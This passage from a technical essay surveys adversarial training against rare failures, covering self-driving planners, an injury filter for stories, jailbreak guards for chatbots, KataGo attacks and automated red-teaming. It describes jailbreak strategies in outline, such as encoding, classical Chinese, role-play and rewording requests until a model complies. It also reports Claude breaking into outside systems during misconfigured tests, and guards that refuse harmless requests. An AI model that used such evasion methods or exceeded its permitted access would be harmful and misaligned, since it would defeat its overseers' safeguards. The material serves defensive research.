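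### Near misses and over-cautious driving

Training on failures can reduce crashes by making a car overly cautious, so a low crash rate alone doesn't show that it drives well. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the driver trained on scripted attacks crashed less than the one trained on replays but completed 10 percentage points less of its routes in recorded traffic.

This is partly a calibration problem, even if the planner never outputs a probability. If other vehicles attack in a large share of training drives, the planner may learn to drive as if attacks were likely in ordinary traffic. Liu and Feng warn that overestimating how often other road users behave dangerously leads to overly cautious decisions, while underestimating it leads to unexpected failures.

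One proposed remedy for the "curse of rarity" is to train only on informative moments, including near misses. A drive that ends in a crash may be uneventful until another vehicle does something dangerous, and the uneventful part adds little to training. Dense learning applies this idea by removing uneventful moments from the training data and joining the critical ones. It began as a way to train simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars, and Michigan Engineering (2023) reported that it could make such tests thousands of times faster.

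The same group has since used dense learning to train the self-driving car itself. Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes a "seesaw problem", in which training on variations of one failure is followed by another form of it or an entirely new failure. According to the announcement, combining crashes with near misses improved safety performance by 90% at the university's test track, though it does not define the measure. It also reports that near misses were about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing. If that ratio held for the fleet, there would be about 20,000 near misses alongside its 20 collisions.

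### From simulated collisions to real crash rates

Every NeuroNCAP test puts the car in an emergency, so its collision rates don't measure how often emergencies happen. Seyam and colleagues reduced SparseDrive's collision rate in these tests from 28.0% to 12.2%. If comparable emergencies occur on one drive in 10,000, the same reduction would prevent about 1.6 collisions per 100,000 drives. That benefit would disappear if the retrained planner also caused one extra collision in every 63,000 ordinary drives, for instance by swerving when nothing was wrong.

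Seyam and colleagues also tested SparseDrive on ordinary driving. Its collision rate was 0.094% before training and 0.088% after, and its paths moved slightly further from those of human drivers. These results suggest that training had no large side effects, but the collision rate varied by 0.02 percentage points between training runs, more than ten times the change that would matter in this example. The test was also open-loop, so it counted planned paths that would have hit something rather than collisions while driving.

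Searching for collisions doesn't show how often they happen, and it leaves out whole types of failure. Zhang, Seyam, Theocharous and their colleagues all used only vehicles as attackers, so none of their experiments shows whether a planner would learn to avoid a child running out from behind a van.

Public crash data can't yet fill these gaps. US regulators have required companies to report incidents involving automated driving since 2021, but the national database does not include miles driven. Only Waymo shares its mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), so researchers can't calculate meaningful crash rates for other companies.

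Even with reliable crash rates, a company would have to compare versions of its planner trained with and without failure examples to measure how much the examples helped. Liu and Feng put the rate of fatal crashes for human drivers at about one per 100 million miles. At that rate, the company would have to drive each version several billion miles to show reliably that the examples had halved the number of fatal crashes. Comparing less serious crashes would take fewer miles because they are more common, but a planner that avoids minor crashes may still fail in the rare situations that kill people.

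## Language classifiers trained from a few known failures

In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, tried copying failure examples, synthesizing them and searching for them, all on a single task. The lab wanted to build a text filter that would never let a certain kind of failure through, whatever the input. Christiano had proposed the project, and Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*.

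### A filter for injuries in stories

A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury to a person or animal. If the probability exceeded the decision threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the first model wrote another. An injury that the classifier missed counted as a catastrophe. The injuries were fictional, but as in Christiano's model, people could check every example only during training.

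Only about 2.4% of the sentences contained an injury. To get more examples, the team used rules of thumb to pick training stories, such as looking for the word "sliced" near a sword but not near bread. It also repeated each injurious snippet (three sentences plus the new one) up to five times. This copying seemed to help in a preliminary experiment, but the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

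The team then added failure examples in three rounds:

- **Unaided attacks:** contractors wrote injurious snippets from scratch, watching the classifier's score as they typed. They could submit a snippet if its score fell below 5%.
- **Paraphrases:** the language model GPT-3 rewrote the contractors' snippets with new names and details. The team kept only versions that the classifier let through, so this was synthesis with an element of search.
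- **Attacks with a tool:** contractors edited existing injurious snippets. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

| Training data | Snippets | Share that people labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Selected stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Unaided attacks | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Attacks with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

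The paraphrases needed human labels because only about 2,600 of the 12,514 contained an injury. If the team had assumed that every paraphrase of an injury also contained one, it would have trained the classifier on nearly 10,000 mislabeled examples. SMOTE makes the same kind of mistake when it labels a car that stops in time as a collision.

The team trained four versions of the classifier, each with one more set of attacks than the last. The training data for every version had 166,210 distinct snippets, because each added attack replaced an ordinary snippet. Attacks and paraphrases made up about 11% of the final version's data.

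### Finding a new failure took twice as long

Contractors then attacked the first and last versions again. The table gives the average time they took to find an injury the classifier missed.

| Method of attack | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% interval 31 to 67 minutes), but the increase is too large to be due to chance. Attackers using the tool needed more time for each version than for the one before. The final version also caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions, and most attacks that fooled it worked on the earlier versions too. Training had therefore removed some failures without introducing many new ones, avoiding the "seesaw problem" seen in self-driving cars.

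The remaining failures also seemed less severe. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each version without knowing which version each attack was against. The worst of the ten against the first version revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst of the ten against the final version only implied that a character's father had died.

These results don't show which method helped most, because each version built on the previous one and the sets of attacks differed greatly in size. Both tests also used the same kinds of attack as the training data, so they provide little evidence about other kinds. The filter is still far from perfectly reliable, since a contractor can defeat it in 26 minutes.

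### Extra copies and automated attackers

The human attacks were such a small part of the training set that the team worried the classifier would learn too little from them. The team tried including them three to five times more often, so a single snippet could appear up to 25 times during training. The effect on performance seemed "close to zero", although the team did not measure it rigorously.

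One possible reason is that the team may have chosen a new threshold here too, as it did after each round of training for its main versions. A new threshold would have cancelled out any general rise in the scores, as with uniform copies of the fleet's collisions.

The team also used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, but it was hard to decide when to reward the model. A driving simulator can detect a collision automatically, but only a person could reliably tell whether a snippet contained an injury the classifier had missed, because a program that could do so would itself be a better classifier.

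As a substitute, the team rewarded the attacker when two classifiers with somewhat different training data gave very different scores. This often turned up a harmless snippet that one classifier had wrongly flagged. The attacker also kept producing similar examples, a problem known as mode collapse.

Such an attacker might still help choose what people should label. In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Daniel Filan that the team had asked people to label snippets on which several classifiers disagreed. This made better use of the labels, but the improvement was too small to include in the paper.

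### Why ordinary stories could not separate the versions

The team also tested all four versions on 100,033 new snippets that nobody had selected for injuries or written as attacks. People found injuries in 2,447 of them.

| Version | Injuries missed | Harmless snippets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Selected stories only | 2 | 25.5% |
| With unaided attacks | 3 | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 27.8% |
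| With tool attacks as well | 2 | 24.5% |

Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with an underlying false negative rate anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340. To have an 80% chance of detecting it if the attacks had halved that rate, the team would have needed roughly 2.3 million snippets, 23 times as many as it used, and it paid for at least two labels on each snippet.

The misses were so few because the threshold was very low, about 0.2%. The team chose the lowest threshold at which people still liked the filtered sentences about as much as the unfiltered ones. At this threshold, the first version cut the share of injurious sentences from 2.4% to an estimated 0.003%, a factor of about 800. The estimate for the final version was 0.002%, but the error bars on both estimates reached zero. As with patient records, most of the improvement came from moving the threshold.

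A threshold this low made the classifier reject about a quarter of harmless snippets. These rejections mattered little in storytelling, because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Ziegler expected such caution to be a bigger problem in tasks with few acceptable answers.

The shortage of misses is only part of the explanation. The team also found no meaningful difference between the versions at higher thresholds, where all of them missed more injuries. The attacks probably did little to help with ordinary stories, which they did not much resemble, but they did no visible harm even though they had replaced a tenth of the ordinary data.

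The test may also have covered a narrow range of injuries. The model that wrote the sentences had trained disproportionately on stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy, because the team had ordered its files incorrectly.

### The team's more critical reading

Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the original hope. The contractors had mostly used a few similar strategies, so other kinds of attack would probably still work. The team also came to think its first announcement had been too positive.

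A later test supported this view. A team member using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a snippet in which a character plainly dies of a gruesome injury. The final classifier scored it 0.10%, below the threshold of 0.18%. The contractors' instructions may explain why the classifier missed such a blatant failure. They had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which led them to write borderline cases. The classifier therefore trained on few obvious injuries worded to escape detection.

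The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack, just as simulated drivers can overfit when they train against a single attack program. If so, attacks took longer partly because familiar tricks had stopped working, rather than because the classifier understood injuries better. More frequent retraining might have forced the contractors to find new tricks, but the team updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool.

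The classifier also seemed to have learned too little from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of held-out attacks harmless, although about two thirds of them contained injuries. The very low threshold could still catch some of these, but the scores were badly calibrated for attacks. The team blamed the model's size (304 million parameters) and the small number of examples.

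Ziegler also regretted the broad definition of injury, which included hints and ambiguous cases. He would have preferred to test with a narrow definition and train with a wider one, to give the filter a safety margin. For the fleet, this might mean training the warning model to treat near misses as dangerous but counting only collisions as failures in the test.

None of this proves that training on attacks can't work. The team thought a larger model, a clearer task and more rounds of attack might have produced a better result.

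### Rapid Response: one attack and up to 1,000 variants

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how quickly a developer could repair a filter after someone had fooled it, rather than how to build one that nobody could fool. They studied jailbreaks, which are messages written to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The chatbots they protected, including GPT-4o, are now old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the comparison between copies and variants is still useful.

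The benchmark has six types of attack, including hiding a request inside another task, writing it in code, and leading up to it gradually over several messages. For each type, the defender sees one successful attack. A language model summarises the strategy behind it and writes up to 1,000 new attacks that use the same strategy for other harmful requests. The defender then fine-tunes a classifier on these new attacks and an equal number of harmless messages. This classifier, called a guard, checks messages before they reach the chatbot.

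Peng and colleagues measured what the variants added by using fewer of them and repeating the remaining examples to keep the data set the same size. When the guard trained on repeated copies of the observed attacks and no variants, an average of 12% of new attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full number of variants.

This is one of the most direct comparisons of duplication and synthesis on safety failures. Copies of one attack contain the same harmful request, so a guard may learn to recognise the request instead of the strategy. The variants change the request and keep the strategy. Models that learned facts from varied texts had a similar advantage over models that saw one text repeatedly.

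Replacing the weakest generator with the strongest also reduced successful attacks, by about 40%, though the improvement was not steady. Some variants were faulty. In one, the attack's framing was intact, but the request had become a question about making an emergency warning signal from household items, and the guard still learned to treat it as an attack.

### Altered attacks and a steady refusal rate

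Attackers adapt, so the benchmark also includes an altered version of each attack type, such as one with a different code or extra misspellings. Training on variants of one example per type cut the success rate of known attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%. So the share of the original success rate that remained was about 16 times as large for altered attacks.

Another defence overfitted more obviously. It used a language model to write text patterns that matched the known attacks and their variants. These patterns worked nearly as well as the fine-tuned guard on known attacks but much worse on altered ones.

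All of Peng and colleagues' test attacks, even the altered ones, belonged to the six types that the guard had trained on. The benchmark therefore measures how well a guard generalises within known failure modes, not how well it covers unknown ones.

A guard could also stop more attacks by blocking more messages of every kind. This was a risk because half of the training examples were attacks, a far higher share than in normal use. After fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues therefore adjusted the guard's threshold until the system refused the same share of harmless messages as before, so any fall in successful attacks had to come from the guard getting better at distinguishing attacks from harmless messages.

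Peng and colleagues set the threshold on the training data, and refusals rose only slightly on a separate sample of harmless messages. But both sets of messages came from the same public collection, and they note that part of the result may reflect the guard becoming familiar with it. Moving the threshold also does not improve calibration.

Rapid response has a more basic limitation for catastrophes, because someone must observe a failure before the repair can begin. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate on its own if a single harmful answer can cause great damage. It is more promising if attackers usually try a new method on minor requests first, or if friendly testers find the method before attackers do.

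### Learning from the attacks themselves

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built a guard that flags messages unlike its original training data and then learns from those messages directly, rather than from variants of them. They tested it on ten types of attack, with about 50 examples of each for learning and another 50 for testing.

The guard reached its best result after a median of two updates, each on a single example. Attacks that followed a fixed template were the easiest to learn. Encoded attacks and attacks translated into Zulu took longer.

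Every example in these updates was an attack, so the guard may have needed only two because it learned to treat any message in code as dangerous. The test contained no harmless messages in code, so it could not reveal this. Yang and colleagues also tested the guard on ordinary English prompts, where it kept an F1 score of about 85%. But about two thirds of those prompts were unsafe, so a guard that blocked every prompt would have scored about 80%, if F1 was calculated with unsafe prompts as the failures to catch.

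### Thirty examples and their harmless counterparts

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* by generating harmless examples alongside the harmful ones. Their system updates a small guard that the security company Sangfor sells to businesses. When someone confirms a new threat, the system starts from at least 30 examples and generates about 4,000, half of them harmless.

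If the threat is a new disguise, such as rewriting requests in classical Chinese, language models apply that disguise to both harmful and harmless requests. If the threat is a new topic, such as help with gambling, the harmless examples are acceptable requests on the same topic, such as requests for advice on avoiding gambling. The guard therefore can't succeed by blocking everything in classical Chinese or everything about gambling.

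Ming and colleagues tested each update mainly on real customer messages held out of training. For two of the threats, they report how many harmful messages the guard caught and how many harmless ones it blocked.

| Threat | Harmful caught, before | Harmful caught, after | Harmless blocked, before | Harmless blocked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 43% | 99% | 18% | 1.5% |
| Requests framed as role-play | 97% | 98% | 67% | 1.7% |

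The original guard already caught nearly all the harmful role-play requests, but it also blocked two thirds of the harmless ones. Training it only on more attacks would have made this worse, so it needed examples of harmless role-play.

The system also filters the generated examples before training, keeping every one that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some easy ones. For gambling, a guard trained on the difficult examples alone caught only 90% of harmful messages and blocked 8.8% of harmless ones.

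The six updates happened in sequence, so they also show how much training on one threat helps with the next. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Threat, in order of training | Original guard | Just before training on this threat | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
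| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on earlier threats raised the score on a later one by only 3 to 11 points. Even training on two kinds of misinformation and two kinds of disguise did not prepare the guard for the next threat. Synthetic examples improved coverage of a failure mode that was already known, but did little to cover the others.

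The guard did generalise within a failure mode. For each of the three disguises, Ming and colleagues reproduced a published attack that they had not used in training, and the final guard's F1 scores were between 92% and 97%. The guard also kept detecting earlier threats, because each update retrains it from its base model on all the examples saved so far. Its score on classical Chinese was still 96.2% after five further updates.

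When Ming and colleagues tested Yang and colleagues' method, it came fairly close on the disguises but scored only 18.8% on misinformation about territory. Those messages looked like ordinary text, so the method's detector did not flag them and the guard never learned from them.

The quality of synthetic examples also depends on the generator's training data. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor's system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers having to take over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, and the models generating the examples were weak in that language. Ming and colleagues did not train a guard on copies of the original 30 examples, so their results can't show how much of the improvement required new examples.

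*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying a few examples also increases the effect of any that an attacker has tampered with.

Other developers try to produce attacks before anyone has used them. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) trains models to hide harmful requests in many invented scenarios and uses the results to train a guard. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard continuously against an attacker that keeps developing new strategies. That guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine benchmarks. This figure does not measure how many harmless messages it blocked.

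## New searches against models already trained on failures

After training a model on failures from a search, a developer can test it on more failures from the same search, or run a new search against the retrained model. Suppose the fleet's simulator contains 50 ways to hit a pedestrian without a warning, and a search has produced 200 examples that cover only 5 of them. The developer trains on 150 examples and tests on the remaining 50 examples. The model may pass every test and still fail in the other 45 ways. If training has fixed those 5, any failure that a new search finds will be one of the other 45.

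The fixed test is still useful for checking that training repaired the intended failures, but the new search is a stricter test of coverage. If the search finds nothing, it may have been too weak, so its result means little without a statement of how much effort went into it.

The two tests can give very different impressions of the same model. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network that identifies which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. An attacking program made the network fail in 91.2% of attempts, but in only 16.2% after the researchers retrained it on such attacks. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the retrained network, then found a weak point that the first had not used. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed disguises for harmful requests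 almost never worked on recent commercial language models, while attacks that adapted to the model did much better.

### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

The most detailed experiments of this kind use the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any person, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations and uses a neural network to judge positions.

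In 2022, researchers trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games. The attacker lost to human amateurs, but it had learned to exploit cyclic groups, which are connected stones that form a closed ring. It placed a few stones, let KataGo surround them, and then surrounded KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing the stones inside it. It didn't, and its estimated chance of winning stayed high even after the ring was lost, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

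Go is a convenient place to study coverage, although a lost game is not a catastrophe. The rules make it clear whether the model has failed, and an attacker can play many thousands of games without harming anyone. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) argues that defence should also be easier in Go than in other domains, because KataGo is so strong and an attacker can only make legal moves.

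The attackers learned by playing against a frozen copy of the model. They could query the model's network for its response to any position, but had no access to its parameters. Training usually began against a version that searched very little. Once an attacker won most of its games, typically 75%, the researchers doubled the amount of search the model used and continued training.

### Practising from known losing positions

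In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded to the original attack by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-written positions containing cyclic groups. Online players found more such positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo played each of these games to the end against itself, so its training covered many continuations of each known failure, but the starting positions still came from people's knowledge of the attack.

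After a year of this training, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the defended model, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This took about 8% of the computing power used to train the defended model. The winning strategy was a slight variation on the old one.

They also found an attack that did not use rings. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move, where each step examines one more continuation. KataGo's 2023 version needs only about 64 steps per move to play at a superhuman level.

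In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and a recent cyclic attack to its training. By May, the gift attacker won none of 200 games, and the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% with KataGo searching 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at the same level of search. A fixed test with only the two earlier attackers would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

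The larger ring also worked against the KataGo of December 2023, so the retraining had probably not created this weakness. The earlier search had settled on a different one. That search used 1,098 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics card), while the later one used 293, so more computing alone had not led the earlier search to the stronger attack.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried iterated adversarial training, which repeats the search after each repair. They began with the undefended KataGo and the original attacker. In each round, they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill.

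Each repaired version, searching 256 steps per move, soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained on, and it usually beat the earlier attackers too. The researchers kept games from all previous rounds in the training data, which probably helped.

To test the final model, they trained a new attacker that had played no part in the nine rounds. It started from an early version of the original attacker, saved before that program had discovered cyclic groups. The new attacker found its own way to exploit them and won 81% of games against the final model when the model searched 512 steps per move. A second new attacker, which started from the finished original, won 91%. The attackers searched 600 steps per move, slightly more than the model, but this doesn't explain their wins, because they still won more than half their games with only 64 steps.

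Training the first of these attackers took less than 5% of the computing power behind the final model. Most of that power had gone into KataGo's ordinary training, though, rather than the defence. The new attacker took about a fifth as much computing power as the nine rounds of defence, including all the attackers used in them.

A weak search for failures can make a model look safe. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the models they had trained to beat, even when those models searched as little as 16 steps. The ninth attacker later beat every version, including those three, even when the models searched much longer. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had become stuck refining the first strategy that had some success.

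### Variants that look alike to people

All the attackers from the nine rounds used cyclic groups, but the rings and the groups inside them varied in size and position. Some inner groups were large, and others were as small as possible. The attacker that won 81% of games left many of its stones open to immediate capture and made KataGo build a ring with several weak links. At the end, the attacker threatened to cut one of these links. KataGo protected the link when it should have captured some of the exposed stones, and it lost the whole ring.

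A person would see most of these as the same trick. An amateur who understands it can capture the inner stones in time, whatever their shape. KataGo evidently learned something narrower from its training games, because its defence against one shape often failed against another. The number of possible shapes is very large, since the ring's size, its position and the inner group can all vary independently.

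KataGo overfitted to the variants of the attack it had trained on. It could repeatedly beat an attacker in games that were never quite the same, so it had learned more than particular games, but it had not learned the general rule that a ring can be captured like any other group. A warning model for the fleet would have the same problem if it learned to expect a child from behind a parked van but still missed one from behind a parked lorry.

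Changing the network's architecture did not solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a transformer, the design behind most language models, and an attacker using cyclic groups (stones connected in a ring) beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 steps. They suspect self-play is the cause. If a program plays only against itself, its opponent may never exploit its mistakes about rings, because the opponent makes the same mistakes.

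Attacks also transferred unevenly between models, as did driving scenes searched against another planner. The ninth attacker never played the December 2023 version of KataGo in training, but won 36% of its games against it when KataGo searched 4,096 steps. The gift attacker won no games against the undefended KataGo or the transformer program.

### Costlier attacks and longer searches

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it could search longer. The undefended program lost 97% of games to the original attacker at 4,096 search steps per move, and 72% even at 10 million. The table shows how often the defended versions lost to the strongest attackers trained specifically against them.

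| Model under attack | Attacker's wins at 4,096 steps | Attacker's wins at 65,536 steps |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |

The two new attackers that did well against the final model at 512 steps won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 steps. The ninth attacker shows that longer search was not a nearly complete defence, although the other two results alone would have suggested that it was. But training the ninth attacker, including all its predecessors, took 26% as much computing power as training the final model.

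Attacks also took more compute over the nine rounds, much as contractors needed twice as long to defeat the retrained injury filter. In the first round, the attacker progressed to a model that searched 1,024 steps after 238 GPU-days of training. The ninth attacker needed 1,005 GPU-days to reach 512 steps. The comparison is not exact because the researchers changed some settings between rounds, and one change probably made the model play better. Attacks did not clearly need more compute when the model searched less. The first new attacker won 60% of games at 256 steps after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original attacker had needed to learn to exploit the undefended KataGo.

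Becoming more robust made the model slightly weaker in ordinary play. The final model won about a third of its games against the undefended KataGo when both searched 4,096 steps, but it remained clearly superhuman.

### What happened when people wrote the attacks

Language researchers had already asked whether it helps to train on examples written to fool a model. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) collected such examples in three rounds and reported that the models became more robust over those rounds. It was less clear whether they improved on other kinds of questions.

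In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment in which hundreds of workers wrote questions about the same Wikipedia passages. Some workers earned a bonus for each question that fooled a model, while others wrote questions without seeing a model. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

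Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on older sets of adversarial questions but worse on most other material. One model, BERT, did significantly better on 9 of 12 other collections when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on questions that had fooled it. On biomedical questions, it gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time after the ordinary training and 23.5% after the adversarial training.

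The search had changed the mix of examples. Questions starting with "when" were about a third as common among those that fooled BERT as among ordinary ones, probably because BERT was already good at dates. Mixing the adversarial questions with the original training data reduced the disadvantage but did not remove it. The route-planning model trained only on its hard cases had also got worse overall.

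That experiment had one round of attack, while Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Workers read one of ten passages and wrote statements that the passage either supported or did not support. A model then had to tell which statements were supported. One group wrote without a model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements a round. Experts wrote a separate test on the same passages without trying to fool any particular model.

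Over the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against a regularly updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. It also did better than the one trained on attacks against a fixed model. The statements written against the updated model were also the most varied. The later gains suggest that judging adversarial training after only a few rounds can underrate it.

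However, the benefit of the twenty rounds was limited to the ten passages. On other collections, all the methods did about equally well, and none clearly improved on the model the researchers had started with. Even on the ten passages, the best model was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people.

### Automated attacks on a language model

Recent work replaces the human attackers with a second language model. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained one model to reword harmful requests so that another would answer them. The attacker earned a reward only if the rewording worked and the answer still served the original request. Without the second condition, it could have succeeded by asking for something harmless. The researchers gave it no examples of known attacks, so that it would have to discover its own.

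They then trained the defending model to refuse the successful rewordings while still answering ordinary requests. The method can repeat this cycle any number of times, but the main results are for a defender after one cycle. On five kinds of attack that the defender had not trained on, the training lowered a score for specific and convincing harmful answers by an average of 43.2%.

One of the five methods uses each refusal to rewrite the request, so it runs a new search against the defender. Its score fell by only 20% to 28%. In a separate test, prompts that the same method had produced earlier against another model never succeeded. The tests used different scoring, but this difference is what one would expect if testing with fixed prompts overstates the defender's success.

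The defence also lowered the model's score on a general test of conversation from 7.42 to 5.50 and made it more likely to refuse harmless requests involving fiction or role-play, though the model refused none of 100 ordinary requests. Some of its resistance may therefore come from avoiding this style of request rather than recognising harm.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender against each other and proposes keeping the attacker afterwards as a reusable tool for testing models. In Go, however, an attacker that had stopped learning soon became a fixed test. A developer who reuses an attacker should keep training it against each new model.

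### Slow coverage or too little variety

The Go results may mean that adding failures to training covers new ones too slowly to be a good defence. KataGo trained on many games against each attacker and still did not learn a rule that amateurs pick up easily. Increasing the share of the same examples probably would not be enough either. The original defence used rings in well under 1% of practice games and the nine rounds used attacks in 18%, but new attackers beat both models.

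The other possible explanation is that the training was too small and too narrow. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, about 1% of the computing power that went into the final model. Each attacker also started from the previous one, so the model trained against nine closely related opponents. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, which limited how many the researchers could find. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and they propose developing ways to find varied attacks with less computing power.

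Work on language models gives this reading some support. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a second defender in the same way but on one fixed family of attacks, and it did not generalise to other kinds as the first defender did. However, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that training an attacker and a defender together tends to make the attacks more alike, which may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar ones. *ReSI* (2026) chooses new sources of attacks and a new mix of training data in every round to avoid a fixed routine.

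The success of a new search depends heavily on how many other failures the model learns to avoid from each one it sees. Suppose an attack has 1,000 equally easy variants, and the model trains on nine of them. If it learns to avoid only those nine, a search that tries variants at random will succeed on its first attempt 99.1% of the time. If each one also teaches it to avoid 49 others, without overlap, the success rate falls to 55%. A model that learned to avoid only the variants it saw would need to train on 450 of them to get the same protection.

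The Go experiments can't show whether greater variety would increase this number, because KataGo never trained on a varied set of attacks. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same number of games, one against attackers descended from a single ancestor and the other against attackers trained independently from many starting points. New attackers, also trained from varied starting points and with equal computing budgets, would then try to beat each copy. If the second copy were much harder to beat, lack of variety would explain a good part of the failure. If both were equally easy to beat, slow coverage would be the better explanation, at least at that scale.

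To test whether the defence scales, the researchers could repeat the experiment with 10, 100 and 1,000 independent attackers and record how much effort it takes to find the next successful attack. The defence would be promising if that effort grew faster than the effort of training against the attacks. They could also leave one category out of training, such as rings with weak links, and search for failures only within it. A model that resisted those attacks would have learned something general about rings. They would have to leave out something as different as the gift attack to find out whether the model had learned to handle unfamiliar dangers.

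## Evidence from deployed language models

Most people who use a chatbot want help with something ordinary, unlike the attackers in the Go experiments, who only wanted to beat KataGo. Records of real use can therefore show how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests, which a red team cannot. They may also contain attacks that the developer never thought of. However, companies rarely run an unprotected system beside a protected one, and they publish little of the data.

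The measured rate of a rare failure depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of its Claude models, many of them from testing and training, for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The search found four, or about one in 120 million. Three of them had already been found among roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000. All four happened in tests that were connected to the internet by mistake and run without the usual cyber safeguards, so neither figure measures how often such break-ins happen when customers use Claude. Four cases would also be a very small set to train on.

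### Turning written rules into examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained guards for Claude that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rapid response generates variants of attacks that someone has observed, but this team started from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories included purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones included explaining high-school chemistry. The team turned the rules into training examples in four steps:

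1. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests that cover all the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model filters out any refusals.
3. Language models and other tools vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the instructions around them or wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
4. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, some of them spread over several messages.

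The last step, which the team calls automated red-teaming, is closer to synthesis than to search, because the attacks come from descriptions rather than from repeated attempts to get past the guard.

More training data helped, and so did more variety in it. With the amount of data fixed, adding more kinds of rewriting generally let the guard catch more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. Leaving out the rules for harmless content made the guard less robust, probably because a guard that can't recognise harmless chemistry needs a higher threshold to avoid blocking it. In preliminary experiments, the team had also trained the chatbot itself on successful attacks, but what it learned did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code.

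### What thousands of hours of attacks found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

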